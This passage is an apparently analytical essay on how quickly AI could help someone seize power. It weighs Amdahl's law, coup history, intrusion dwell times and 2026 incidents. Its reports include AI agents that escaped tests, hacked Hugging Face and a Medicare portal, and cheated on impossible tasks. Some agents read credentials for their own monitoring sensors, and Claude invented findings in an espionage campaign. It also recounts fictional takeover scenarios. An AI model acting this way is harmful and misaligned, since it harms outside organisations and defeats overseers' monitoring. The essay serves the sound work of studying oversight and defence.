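Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that the test gave the same failing grade to an agent that admitted failure and an agent caught cheating, so an agent with an impossible task lost nothing by trying to cheat. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the behaviour, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by Fortune. His explanation fits the cheating better than the self-sacrifice, since the agents that gave up their own runs for the group could expect no marks for it. Training in collaboration seems a likelier cause of the self-sacrifice.

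Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe was close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is his personal estimate and that no investigation has measured that chance. Cotra's "halfway" is also a personal estimate rather than a measurement.

According to Financiarul, Fortune counts the attack among more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including the websites of US government agencies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks it as the most severe incident the company has found involving its own models. The count may reflect how hard companies are now looking as much as how often agents misbehave.

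### People directing agents: GTG-1002

The other case is closer to a plotter with an AI workforce. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it called GTG-1002. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. Its operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets and succeeded in only a few cases. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

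Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. They decided, for example, when to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen logins to go further, and what data to take. If people do only a fifth to a tenth of the work, the same staff can in principle run five to ten times as many operations. If each of the thirty targets required four to six decisions, the operators made only 120 to 180 in all. This takes up much less of a leader's attention, though the July agents removed far more of the human role.

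The operators also had to check Claude's findings, because it often overstated them and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have logins that didn't work, for example, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Checking takes a person's time, so the gain from automation was probably smaller than Claude's share of the work suggests.

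Recruiting was easy because the operators could start as many copies of Claude as their accounts allowed, but they had to deceive the copies. They told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests, and gave it small tasks that looked harmless separately. A human hacker hired on those terms might have grown suspicious as the job went on. Forethought worries that a leader could deceive an AI system in a similar way, by telling it that his orders were lawful.

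The group was caught because it was using another company's AI. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. A government that ran its own model on its own hardware would have no outside provider to notice the activity and cut off its access.

Several security specialists doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that would help other defenders look for the same attackers, and noted that the group had relied on ordinary tools that existing defences can already detect. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, questioned why attackers should get so much more out of these models than anyone else. Anthropic first announced that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected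 this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic also sells AI for defence, so it had a commercial reason to present the threat as new. None of this shows that the campaign didn't happen, but outsiders can't check the figure of 80 to 90 percent, and it isn't clear what Anthropic was counting. If it counted individual actions, routine scans could make up most of the total even if they mattered little to the campaign.

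## If thinking became nearly instant, how much faster could power be gathered?

Suppose GTG-1002's campaign would have taken human hackers ten months, and AI did nine months of that work instantly. The human operators would still need a month to do the rest, so the campaign could run at most ten times faster.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point in 1967 about machines with many processors. Engineers now write Amdahl's law as

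new time = old time × ((1 - f) + f/s),

where f is the share of the old time that goes faster and s is how many times faster it goes. Suppose a leader's rise takes ten years, and AI makes 80 percent of that time run a hundred times faster. Those eight years shrink to about a month, the other two stay as they were, and the rise takes just over two years. An AI a million times faster would save only the month.

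| Share of a ten-year rise that AI speeds up | Total time if that share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 2 years |
| 95% | 1.5 years | 7 months | 6 months |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 73 days | 37 days |

Even if everything else became instant, a ten-year rise to power could fit into ten days only if the steps that can't be sped up took no more than about 0.27 percent of the original time. At a hundred times human speed, the rise would take at least 37 days, even with no slow steps. At a thousand times, the steps that speed up would take almost four days, leaving about six for those that don't.

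The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, so when slow steps run at the same time, only the longest should be counted. It also leaves out any work that AI adds, such as the human review that already slows software companies. Nobody has measured f for a real rise to power, including the Free Officers'.

### How fast are AI systems now?

Estimates of s range from less than one to ten thousand, depending on the AI's task. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI systems wrote more than 500 times as many words per second as the debaters.

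AI has much less of an advantage in longer work. At 100 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a large model, a copy of GPT-5 would take between 17 minutes and almost three hours to write the tokens Epoch AI counted for software work that takes a person an hour. A single copy could therefore be anywhere from nearly four times faster than the person to nearly three times slower. An agent also has to wait while programs run and websites respond. Many copies can share the work, but only if it divides well.

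Forecasts of future systems assume much higher speeds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would take in information and act at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that even on cautious assumptions about hardware, a machine could think roughly ten thousand times faster than a person. Like Bostrom's ratio, their figure comes from comparing hardware with neurons, not from timing a system.

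Thinking faster is of little use to an agent that fails partway through a long task. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that this horizon doubles about every seven months. Anthropic and AISI have since estimated about every four. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from 16 hours, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little over two years.

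But a horizon is measured at a 50 percent success rate, so an agent would complete ten tasks of that length in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. An agent can retry a failed program many times, but a plotter whose agent botches an approach to a general may not get another chance.

There is also a little evidence about whole processes. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a commentary by an OpenAI employee, describes a METR study of AI research at Anthropic. METR found that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI had made its share of the work instant, Amdahl's law would mean that this share had taken half of the original time and that AI had not sped up the other half. If AI had made its share ten times faster, that share would have taken about 56 percent of the original time. Critics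 replied that Anthropic's spending on computing had grown even faster, in which case AI may have contributed less. They also complained that the company had removed a lot of data from the public report.

### Steps that faster thinking does not shorten

Even if thinking were nearly instant, hardware would still have to be built and moved. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a power plant or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build, not counting permits. Tesla's Shanghai factory was exceptionally quick and still took ten months. Better planning could remove mistakes and idle days, but concrete takes weeks to gain its strength, ships take weeks to cross an ocean, and some of the machines come from a few suppliers with long queues. Anyone who needs even one new factory could not gather power in ten days, since even the Shanghai factory took about thirty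 times as long.

An experiment takes at least as long as the process it studies. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, and faster analysis could not have shortened that wait. Weapons need testing too, and the results of each test help determine the next one. The F-35 fighter first flew in 2006, but the Pentagon approved full-rate production only in 2024. Much of that delay came from management and politics, which AI might reduce, so physical limits explain only part of the 18 years.

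Institutions follow set schedules. The United States elects a president every four years, and its government budgets by the year. A defendant in a federal lawsuit normally has 21 days to answer. The FDA must announce a meeting of its outside advisers at least 15 days ahead, which, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, may be one reason the meeting on Pfizer's vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. Legislators set such periods so that other people have time to read, object and organise. A judge still decides when to hear a case, even though an AI can write a legal brief in a minute.

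A bid for power may also have to wait for a crisis or a rival's mistake. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar fell within two months, for reasons that had little to do with Lenin. The Nazi party won 2.6 percent of the vote in May 1928 and 18.3 percent in September 1930, after the Depression had reached Germany. Neither Lenin nor the Nazis could have made their opportunity come sooner by thinking faster, though both had organisations ready when it came. A plotter with AI might be able to cause a crisis himself, for example by attacking a power grid, but the authorities would then start looking for whoever did it.

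### What the sceptics argue

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish three stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the major economic and social effects to take decades, however quickly the models improve.

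In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan describes factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came from putting power wherever it was needed and rearranging the building around an assembly line. Owners also had to change how they hired and trained workers, and the whole process took 40 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) applies this to an AI that improves its own design, and argues that its power would remain limited because many of the limits lie outside the AI. One example is American air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although everyone can see the drawbacks. Another example is less convincing, because the delay it describes apparently ended as soon as a default setting changed.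 Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day. Their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began selecting such models automatically.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since qualified the argument. In May 2026, in the newsletter named after their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they acknowledged that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They treat whether attackers gain more than defenders as a separate question, and they want governments to prepare for attacks by making society more resilient. The concession matters for a bid for power because a group might be able to paralyse a government for a week without the kind of reorganisation that took factories 40 years, even though running the country with AI would require it.

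The two also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research Claude was leading. Narayanan responded that even complete automation of tasks would cause no sudden jump, because people would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He thinks this human bottleneck also keeps people in control, and that a closed loop with no people in it could destroy the balance. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), he still expects the process to take decades.

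One reply, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that the first effects of AI may be gradual but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. That seems logically right. The forty years spent rearranging factories are evidence of how quickly people reorganise work, but weaker evidence of how quickly an AI could do it if nobody had to be retrained.

Amodei is far more optimistic than Narayanan and Kapoor about what AI will do, but in 2024 he also listed what could hold back a system much more intelligent than any person:

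- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and so do many experiments that use them.
- The data may not exist. A brilliant particle physicist still needs results from an accelerator.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody could predict them much better than people do now.
- Laws and other people's wishes rule out many actions.
- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

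Dario Amodei guessed that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. That is a tenfold speed-up from systems that might think a hundred times faster than people. Amdahl's law gives the same result if about 9 percent of the original time can't be shortened.

The legal and human limits are weaker for a usurper than for a drug company. Amodei argued that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or hurt people to save time, but an AI helping with a coup has already abandoned that restraint. He also expected intelligence to find ways around the other limits over time, though never to remove them entirely. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he treated the same speed as a danger. He imagined a state or company seizing power with 50 million AI geniuses in a data centre, which could take ten cognitive actions for every one that people took.

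### Could research and factories speed up too?

Forethought replies to the sceptics that the slow steps would speed up too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could advance enough to raise average progress across fields. With so much thinking available, scientists could also design each experiment with extreme care and get more from old data.

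The paper models how much laboratories would hold research back. It treats total research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical work and equipment. If thinking were the only input, making progress ten times faster immediately would take about 21.5 times as much thinking. With laboratories unchanged, it would take about 80 times as much. That is a small obstacle, because the paper predicts that AI research effort will grow at least ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

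Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula has no minimum time, because enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Under Amdahl's law, extra thinking cannot shorten a step that has to take two months. Research probably contains both kinds of step. In one version of the paper's model, AI researchers do the divisible tasks first and then have to wait for experiments that must follow one another. Ten million times the effort then raises technological growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, about thirteenfold. According to the paper, this makes a century of progress in a decade much less certain, especially as good ideas also get harder to find.

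Even fitting a full century of progress into a decade would be only a tenfold speed-up. A weapons programme that would have taken ten years would take one, which would alarm any rival but is still much longer than ten days.

Forethought also expects an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. Suppose automated factories could double in number every two years if they only built more factories. If three quarters of them did that and the rest made other goods, their number would multiply by 1.75 every two years and double in about two and a half. Robots might multiply faster. Suppose a robot can replace a worker who earns $50,000 a year, and can work five times as many hours. It then does $250,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it pays for itself in under six months, and its owner can buy another.

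Factories were making about 10,000 humanoid robots a year when the paper appeared. Seven doublings from 10,000 would give 1.28 million, roughly the number of people on active duty in the US armed forces. If each doubling took six months, this would take three and a half years. The paper points out that fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week, so physics allows much faster growth. At that rate, seven doublings would take less than seven weeks. But no one knows how to build a machine that reproduces like a fly, and the paper compares the skill of 2025 robots at handling unfamiliar objects to that of an extremely drunk person.

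Forethought expects people to build the first capable robots, so growth would start gradually. It thinks permits will not slow this growth for long, because any country that waived them could soon have most of the world's industry. That argument is persuasive for a country, but a private plotter would need somebody's factories and somebody's permission for years while his army grew.

### Routes that avoid the slow steps

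Amdahl's law gives the minimum time for one list of steps. The best reply to the sceptics is that a different list may take less time. If building a factory takes ten months, a plotter can try to take over an existing one. The fastest route open to him sets the minimum time, and an AI that thinks quickly can examine a great many routes before choosing.

Rulers have taken such shortcuts before. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Fifty-two days later, on 23 March, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament's approval. After that, neither elections nor parliamentary procedure slowed him down. But he had spent more than a decade trying to become chancellor, and he had thousands of stormtroopers to intimidate the deputies.

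Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could gather power on its own. In their book's story, an AI called Sable copies itself out of the company that made it. It gets money online and recruits people, some of whom don't know what they are working for. It then arranges the release of an engineered virus that causes cancers. The survivors depend on AI for treatment and on robots to replace lost workers, so they give it more chips and machines. Sable builds very little for itself until late in the story. It doesn't kill everyone at the start because it needs people to keep the power stations and chip factories running.

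They don't claim that events would go this way. They argue that the winner is easier to predict than the moves, as when an amateur plays a chess program. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky had described a much faster route. An AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form a tiny factory that builds molecular machines. This would replace years of construction with a few deliveries, if the design worked almost at the first attempt.

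A chess program can test millions of moves without playing them because the rules determine exactly what each one does. No such rules exist for how a new molecule will behave in a human body or what a frightened general will do. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would learn far more than people do from the same evidence, and so would need fewer trials. That may be true, but it assumes that intelligence can overcome a small f, which is the point in dispute.

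### What has to exist before a shortcut does

Each shortcut depends on something that other people have already built, and on their having left it within reach.

| Slow step | Shortcut | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | Stealing or renting computing power | Chips that an outsider can get at, and owners who don't notice the use |
| Making weapons | Taking control of an army's drones or robots | Enough automated weapons to defeat the soldiers who remain, with a system that can command them |
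| Earning money | Stealing it or taking over a rich company | Large transfers that no person has to approve and no bank can reverse in time |
| Passing laws and budgets | Giving orders directly to offices | Staff or AI systems that obey without waiting for a court or parliament |
| Building a laboratory | Ordering the work from commercial ones | Firms that don't check what an order is for, and a design that needs little testing |

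The first of these shortcuts already exists on a small scale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's computers and logins, and OpenAI had not foreseen how they would communicate. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that defenders can't list every route in advance, at least for software. Nothing comparable has happened with an army or a chip factory.

Suppose a shortcut works only if five separate things are in place, and each has an even chance. The shortcut then has a 1 in 32 chance of being open. But if there are twenty such shortcuts and they are independent, the chance that at least one is open is about 47 percent, so it isn't enough for a sceptic to show that each is unlikely. The shortcuts are not independent, however, because one precaution can close several of them. For example, if a human inside the weapon's own base has to confirm every order to fire, it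 no longer matters which of the headquarters' computers an intruder controls.

Shortcuts in science also rest on earlier slow work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to determine as many protein structures as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted in one year. AlphaFold did get around an experimental bottleneck, but it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined and published since the 1970s, and people still have to test whether a protein does what they want. Where no such archive exists, an AI would have to collect the data first. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly disputes the idea that capable systems can get around most obstacles. It calls these bottlenecks structural and expects people and AI agents to work on them together for some time.

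The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is therefore inconvenient, but it also protects against intruders. An intruder can't use AI to command an air traffic system that was designed before computer networks. As organisations connect their equipment and let AI run it, they remove slow steps for themselves and for anyone who takes over. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability, which is a property of the system, from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They think people can keep capable AI from becoming powerful by limiting its access. The shortcuts in the table are available where people have failed to limit that access.

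So a seizure lasting ten days might be possible only after companies and governments had spent years automating the things it would use. A president could speed this up by ordering his army to automate, and could present the order as modernisation. An AI acting alone would have to wait for people to automate these things, persuade them to hurry, or find a route that needs less automation. If it waited, the process would still take years, but people would do the work for it.

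## How much time would others have to notice and respond?

Before opponents can stop a bid for power, they have to notice it, find out who is responsible, decide what to do and act. They succeed only if they finish within the detection window. Suppose a government takes ten days to notice that something is wrong, nine to identify the culprit, fourteen to agree on a response and two to carry it out. Those 35 days fit into a window of a year, but not into one of ten days. If AI monitors cut noticing and identifying to an hour each, the government would still need about 16 days, because agreeing on a response and carrying it out would take as long as before.

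Opponents can sometimes act before they know whom they are fighting. In July 2026, Hugging Face locked out its attackers a week before OpenAI found that they were OpenAI's own agents. A government could disconnect a data centre or order troops back to barracks without knowing whose plot it was stopping. But an unidentified plotter can try again, and may be helping to plan the response.

If a president uses AI to seize power, everyone may know who is responsible. Deciding whether to stop him takes longest, because the people who could do it may have a legal duty to obey him, fear him, or want him to win. An AI acting alone has fewer defenders, and its owner can usually switch it off without a court's permission, so noticing the attempt and identifying the AI behind it are likely to take longest.

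### Nine years of warning in Germany

On 8 November 1923 Hitler tried to start a revolution from a Munich beer hall. The police ended the attempt the next day by firing on his marchers. He did not become chancellor until 30 January 1933, so for more than nine years his opponents knew that he wanted to overthrow the republic and had been willing to use force.

German authorities repeatedly decided to do little about Hitler and the Nazi party. A Munich court convicted Hitler of treason in 1924 but gave him the minimum sentence of five years, and refused to deport him to Austria although the law called for it. He was out of prison that December. In August 1930 officials at Prussia's interior ministry wrote a memorandum arguing that the Nazi party was a treasonable conspiracy, but the national government did not ban the party. It did ban the stormtroopers in April 1932, but a new chancellor,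 Franz von Papen, lifted the ban two months later.

After his putsch failed, Hitler decided to seek power through elections. Most of his later preparations were therefore legal, and politicians could disagree about how dangerous he was. Communists and several right-wing leagues also threatened the republic in those years, and most never came close to ruling. The Nazis hardly seemed worth suppressing after their poor result in the 1928 election. By July 1932 they had 37 percent of the vote, and a ban might have started a civil war.

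Hitler's opponents also distrusted one another. In November 1932 the Social Democrats and Communists together won more votes than the Nazis, but the Communists treated the Social Democrats as fascists. The conservatives around President Hindenburg thought they could use Hitler's popularity and still control him, because his first cabinet included only two other Nazis.

Hitler's final steps took 24 days. The parliament building, the Reichstag, burned on 27 February 1933. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the police began arresting Communists by the thousand. Parliament passed the Enabling Act on 23 March. Cutting those 24 days to two would have made little difference, because by the time of the fire Hitler's opponents had already missed their best chances to stop him.

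Other opponents have stopped a seizure of power within days or hours. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and the government fled, but workers across the country went on strike, senior officials refused to cooperate, and the putsch collapsed after four days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at about half past ten at night. Members of parliament, some of whom climbed over fences to get in, voted to cancel it less than three hours later.

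Both responses worked partly because people could refuse or hesitate. Civil servants in Berlin refused to work for the rebels, and many soldiers in Seoul were reluctant to use force against the politicians. An automated army or civil service loyal to a single leader might not hesitate. That could hurt a coup's opponents more than having less warning would.

### How long do computer intruders stay hidden?

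Nobody keeps statistics on how long bids for power go undetected, but security companies publish annual figures for computer break-ins. They call the time between an intruder's entry and detection "dwell time". *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to a news summary on the website Fixed Intel, so defenders now detect break-ins much faster than they did a decade ago.

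Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of only three days for 661 cases, most of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Customers whose systems Sophos already monitored had a median of two days, compared with five days for those who called Sophos in after an attack. The two groups may differ in other ways, so monitoring may not explain the whole gap.

Intruders have sped up more sharply. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, measures "breakout time", the time criminals take to move from the first computer they enter to others on the network. It averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents and puts the time from entry to data theft at 72 minutes in the fastest cases, which KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident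 Response Report 2026* (2026) describes as the fastest quarter of intrusions.

| Measure | Earlier figure | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time before detection | 11 days (2024) | 14 days | Kutscher |
| Median time before detection, espionage | – | 122 days | Kutscher |
| Average breakout time | about 48 minutes (2024, from the reported 65 percent rise in speed) | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
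| Time to data theft, fastest quarter of intrusions | 285 minutes (a year earlier) | 72 minutes | KBI.Media |
| Median time for one criminal group to hand access to another | more than 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds | Kutscher |

An average breakout time of 29 minutes and a median detection time of three days would mean that intruders spread about 150 times faster than defenders notice them. The two figures come from companies with different customers, so the ratio is rough. Sophos found that data theft came about 79 hours after the start of an attack and less than two hours before detection, so defenders often noticed just too late to stop it. In Sophos's cases, attackers also chose times outside business hours to launch about 88 percent of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

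Spies try to stay inside a network, unlike criminals who want a ransom, who act quickly. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the median largely to intruders who hid in devices such as routers, which often lack software to record their activity. One kind of malicious program, BRICKSTORM, stayed on networks for nearly 400 days, far longer than the 90 days for which many organisations keep their logs. Someone plotting to seize power would probably stay hidden like a spy while preparing, then move quickly like an extortionist during the seizure.

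How much of this is due to AI is uncertain. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both say AI is speeding up attacks. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were a direct result of AI. Sophos's investigators could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video that the intended victim reported. The sharp fall in hand-off time also has a simpler explanation, which is that the group that breaks in now often installs the second group's software in advance. All four companies sell protection against attacks, and their figures leave out undetected intruders.

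### AI incidents of 2026

Several AI incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for much longer than a typical break-in. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

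In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by the security firm Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) explains that Irregular had given the model internet access by mistake. One of the invented companies in the test shared its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed the real company's password. In the other two cases, it found login details on public websites. Google says Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real.

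Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations during similarly misconfigured tests, beginning in April. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop once it detected that it was inside real companies. The article also reports that Irregular told all the affected AI companies about the problem in late July.

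| Incident | Action | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June, at around 4 to 5 a.m. | By 12 August | 10 September to the agency, 24 September to the public |
| Claude in three organisations | From April | By late July | 30 July |
| Gemini in three companies | May | End of July | 18 September |

The Medicare case is the easiest to divide into stages, because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes. OpenAI's security team, reviewing billions of agent runs, had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts".

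Then, at 2.42 in the morning, OpenAI emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, first saw the message almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began checking it on Monday, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and took the portal offline at six that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the flaw that Saturday, nine days after the email.

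The portal therefore stayed online for 88 days after the break-in, 83 of them before OpenAI sent its email. The government's own systems had detected nothing. The officials who handled the email may have moved slowly because they rated the incident's impact as low, and they would probably hurry if they thought someone was taking over the country. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". But nobody could have known that the impact was minor before investigating.

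Google publicly confirmed the Gemini break-ins about seven weeks after learning of them. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that it did so only after the Wall Street Journal had covered them. Google had made sure the three companies knew, and thought a public announcement unnecessary because they had suffered no damage. Anthropic published within days of discovery, so almost all of its delay came before then.

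OpenAI had signs of the attack on Hugging Face before the alert of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen an agent use the improvised message board about a month earlier. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these signs could have led it to respond sooner.

### Have the windows shrunk from years to days?

There is good evidence that attackers are carrying out single computer operations faster, and some evidence that AI is helping them. Compare the Cloud's *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days* (2026) describes an intruder who used about a dozen AI agents to write and test code for evading three companies' security products. Sophos estimated that the work would have taken a human team several weeks, but the agents finished it in days.

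The claim about political power goes much further, since shrinking Hitler's nine years of warning to ten days would make it more than 300 times shorter. Data theft in the fastest quarter of intrusions became about four times faster in a year. The criminals' hand-off became more than a thousand times faster in three years, yet the median intrusion lasted longer in 2025 than in 2024. As Amdahl's law would lead us to expect, speeding up one step did not speed up everything else.

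No one has yet used AI agents to take over a state, so any estimate of how long it would take is an extrapolation. A break-in does not make soldiers obey or officials carry out orders. A seizure might take only days once governments had automated their armies and offices, but the security companies' figures are no evidence that the automation itself would happen that fast.

There is better evidence that the early signs could go unseen. The Medicare and Gemini break-ins took weeks or months to come to light, although neither AI seems to have planned to stay hidden for long. Opponents could have weeks to respond and still be too late, since a plotter who needs 60 days will beat opponents who need 88. But much of the delay in the two break-ins came from companies that weren't checking their own records or didn't promptly tell the people affected, and those problems are easier to deal with than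 a very fast opponent.

### What would help the defenders?

Defenders can use AI too. Anthropic's head of safeguards told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar break-ins on Australian government websites. A person reading 300 transcripts a day would need more than 900 years to read 100 million, so software must have done most of the reading. Such a review can still miss break-ins, and outsiders have only the company's statement to rely on.

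Faster analysis helps only if the evidence exists. Palo Alto Networks often found signs of an intrusion in the logs afterwards, but during the attack the defenders had to piece them together from several systems. Sophos found firewalls that kept their logs for only seven days by default, and some that kept them for only 24 hours. AI companies seem better placed, since OpenAI could search its agents' records from months earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is now reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025. A plotter who relies on such agents may therefore leave more evidence than one who talks to colonels in private, as long as he cannot delete it.

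Failed attempts also give warning. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to discover the Medicare break-in and prompted Irregular to tell Google about Gemini, so a conspicuous incident exposed others that were harder to see. METR had documented 44 earlier incidents by May 2026 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

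The warnings have had some effect, as Carlsmith thought they might. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had paused some of its training, and Australia had set up a task force and was planning AI safety legislation for 2027. But in the United States, President Trump had rejected limits on AI development because he was more worried about losing the country's lead over China. Legislation is also slow, and those seeking power can learn from warnings too. Hitler learned from the failed putsch of 1923 to stay within the law until he was chancellor.

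### Proposals to lengthen the window

Continuous monitoring has the most direct evidence. After the Medicare incident, OpenAI began watching its models during training and raising an alarm when they used the internet without permission. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that these and other changes let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for Medicare. That is a single case, and OpenAI knew Australian politicians were watching. AISI stopped its own agents within an hour of noticing them, but they had already been active for three days.

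An attacker may target the monitoring itself. Axios reported that on 19 July OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Anyone relying on monitoring therefore has to keep it out of the agents' reach. If the plotter is the chief executive, the monitoring also has to be outside his control.

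Mandatory incident reporting would mostly shorten the delay between discovery and response. If a law had required OpenAI to tell Services Australia within 48 hours of recording the incident, the portal would have gone offline about 62 days after the break-in instead of 88. The law would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Sydney hearing that the company would support such a rule and had learned to share even partial information. A government would also need people to read the reports promptly, and checking a public inbox once a day is not enough. If a head of state is the suspect, the reports would have to reach parliament or the courts as well as the agencies he commands.

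Outside investigators could find things that a company overlooks or would prefer not to publish. METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be allowed to run the models, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, which is too slow to stop a seizure of power that takes ten days. Evaluators who already worked inside the company could start sooner. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

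The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far of what outsiders can do, since it found a likely motive within days. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied on AI. The investigators also arrived after the attack, by invitation. Nobody has tested whether evaluators stationed in a company would notice a plot that its chief executive was trying to hide from them.

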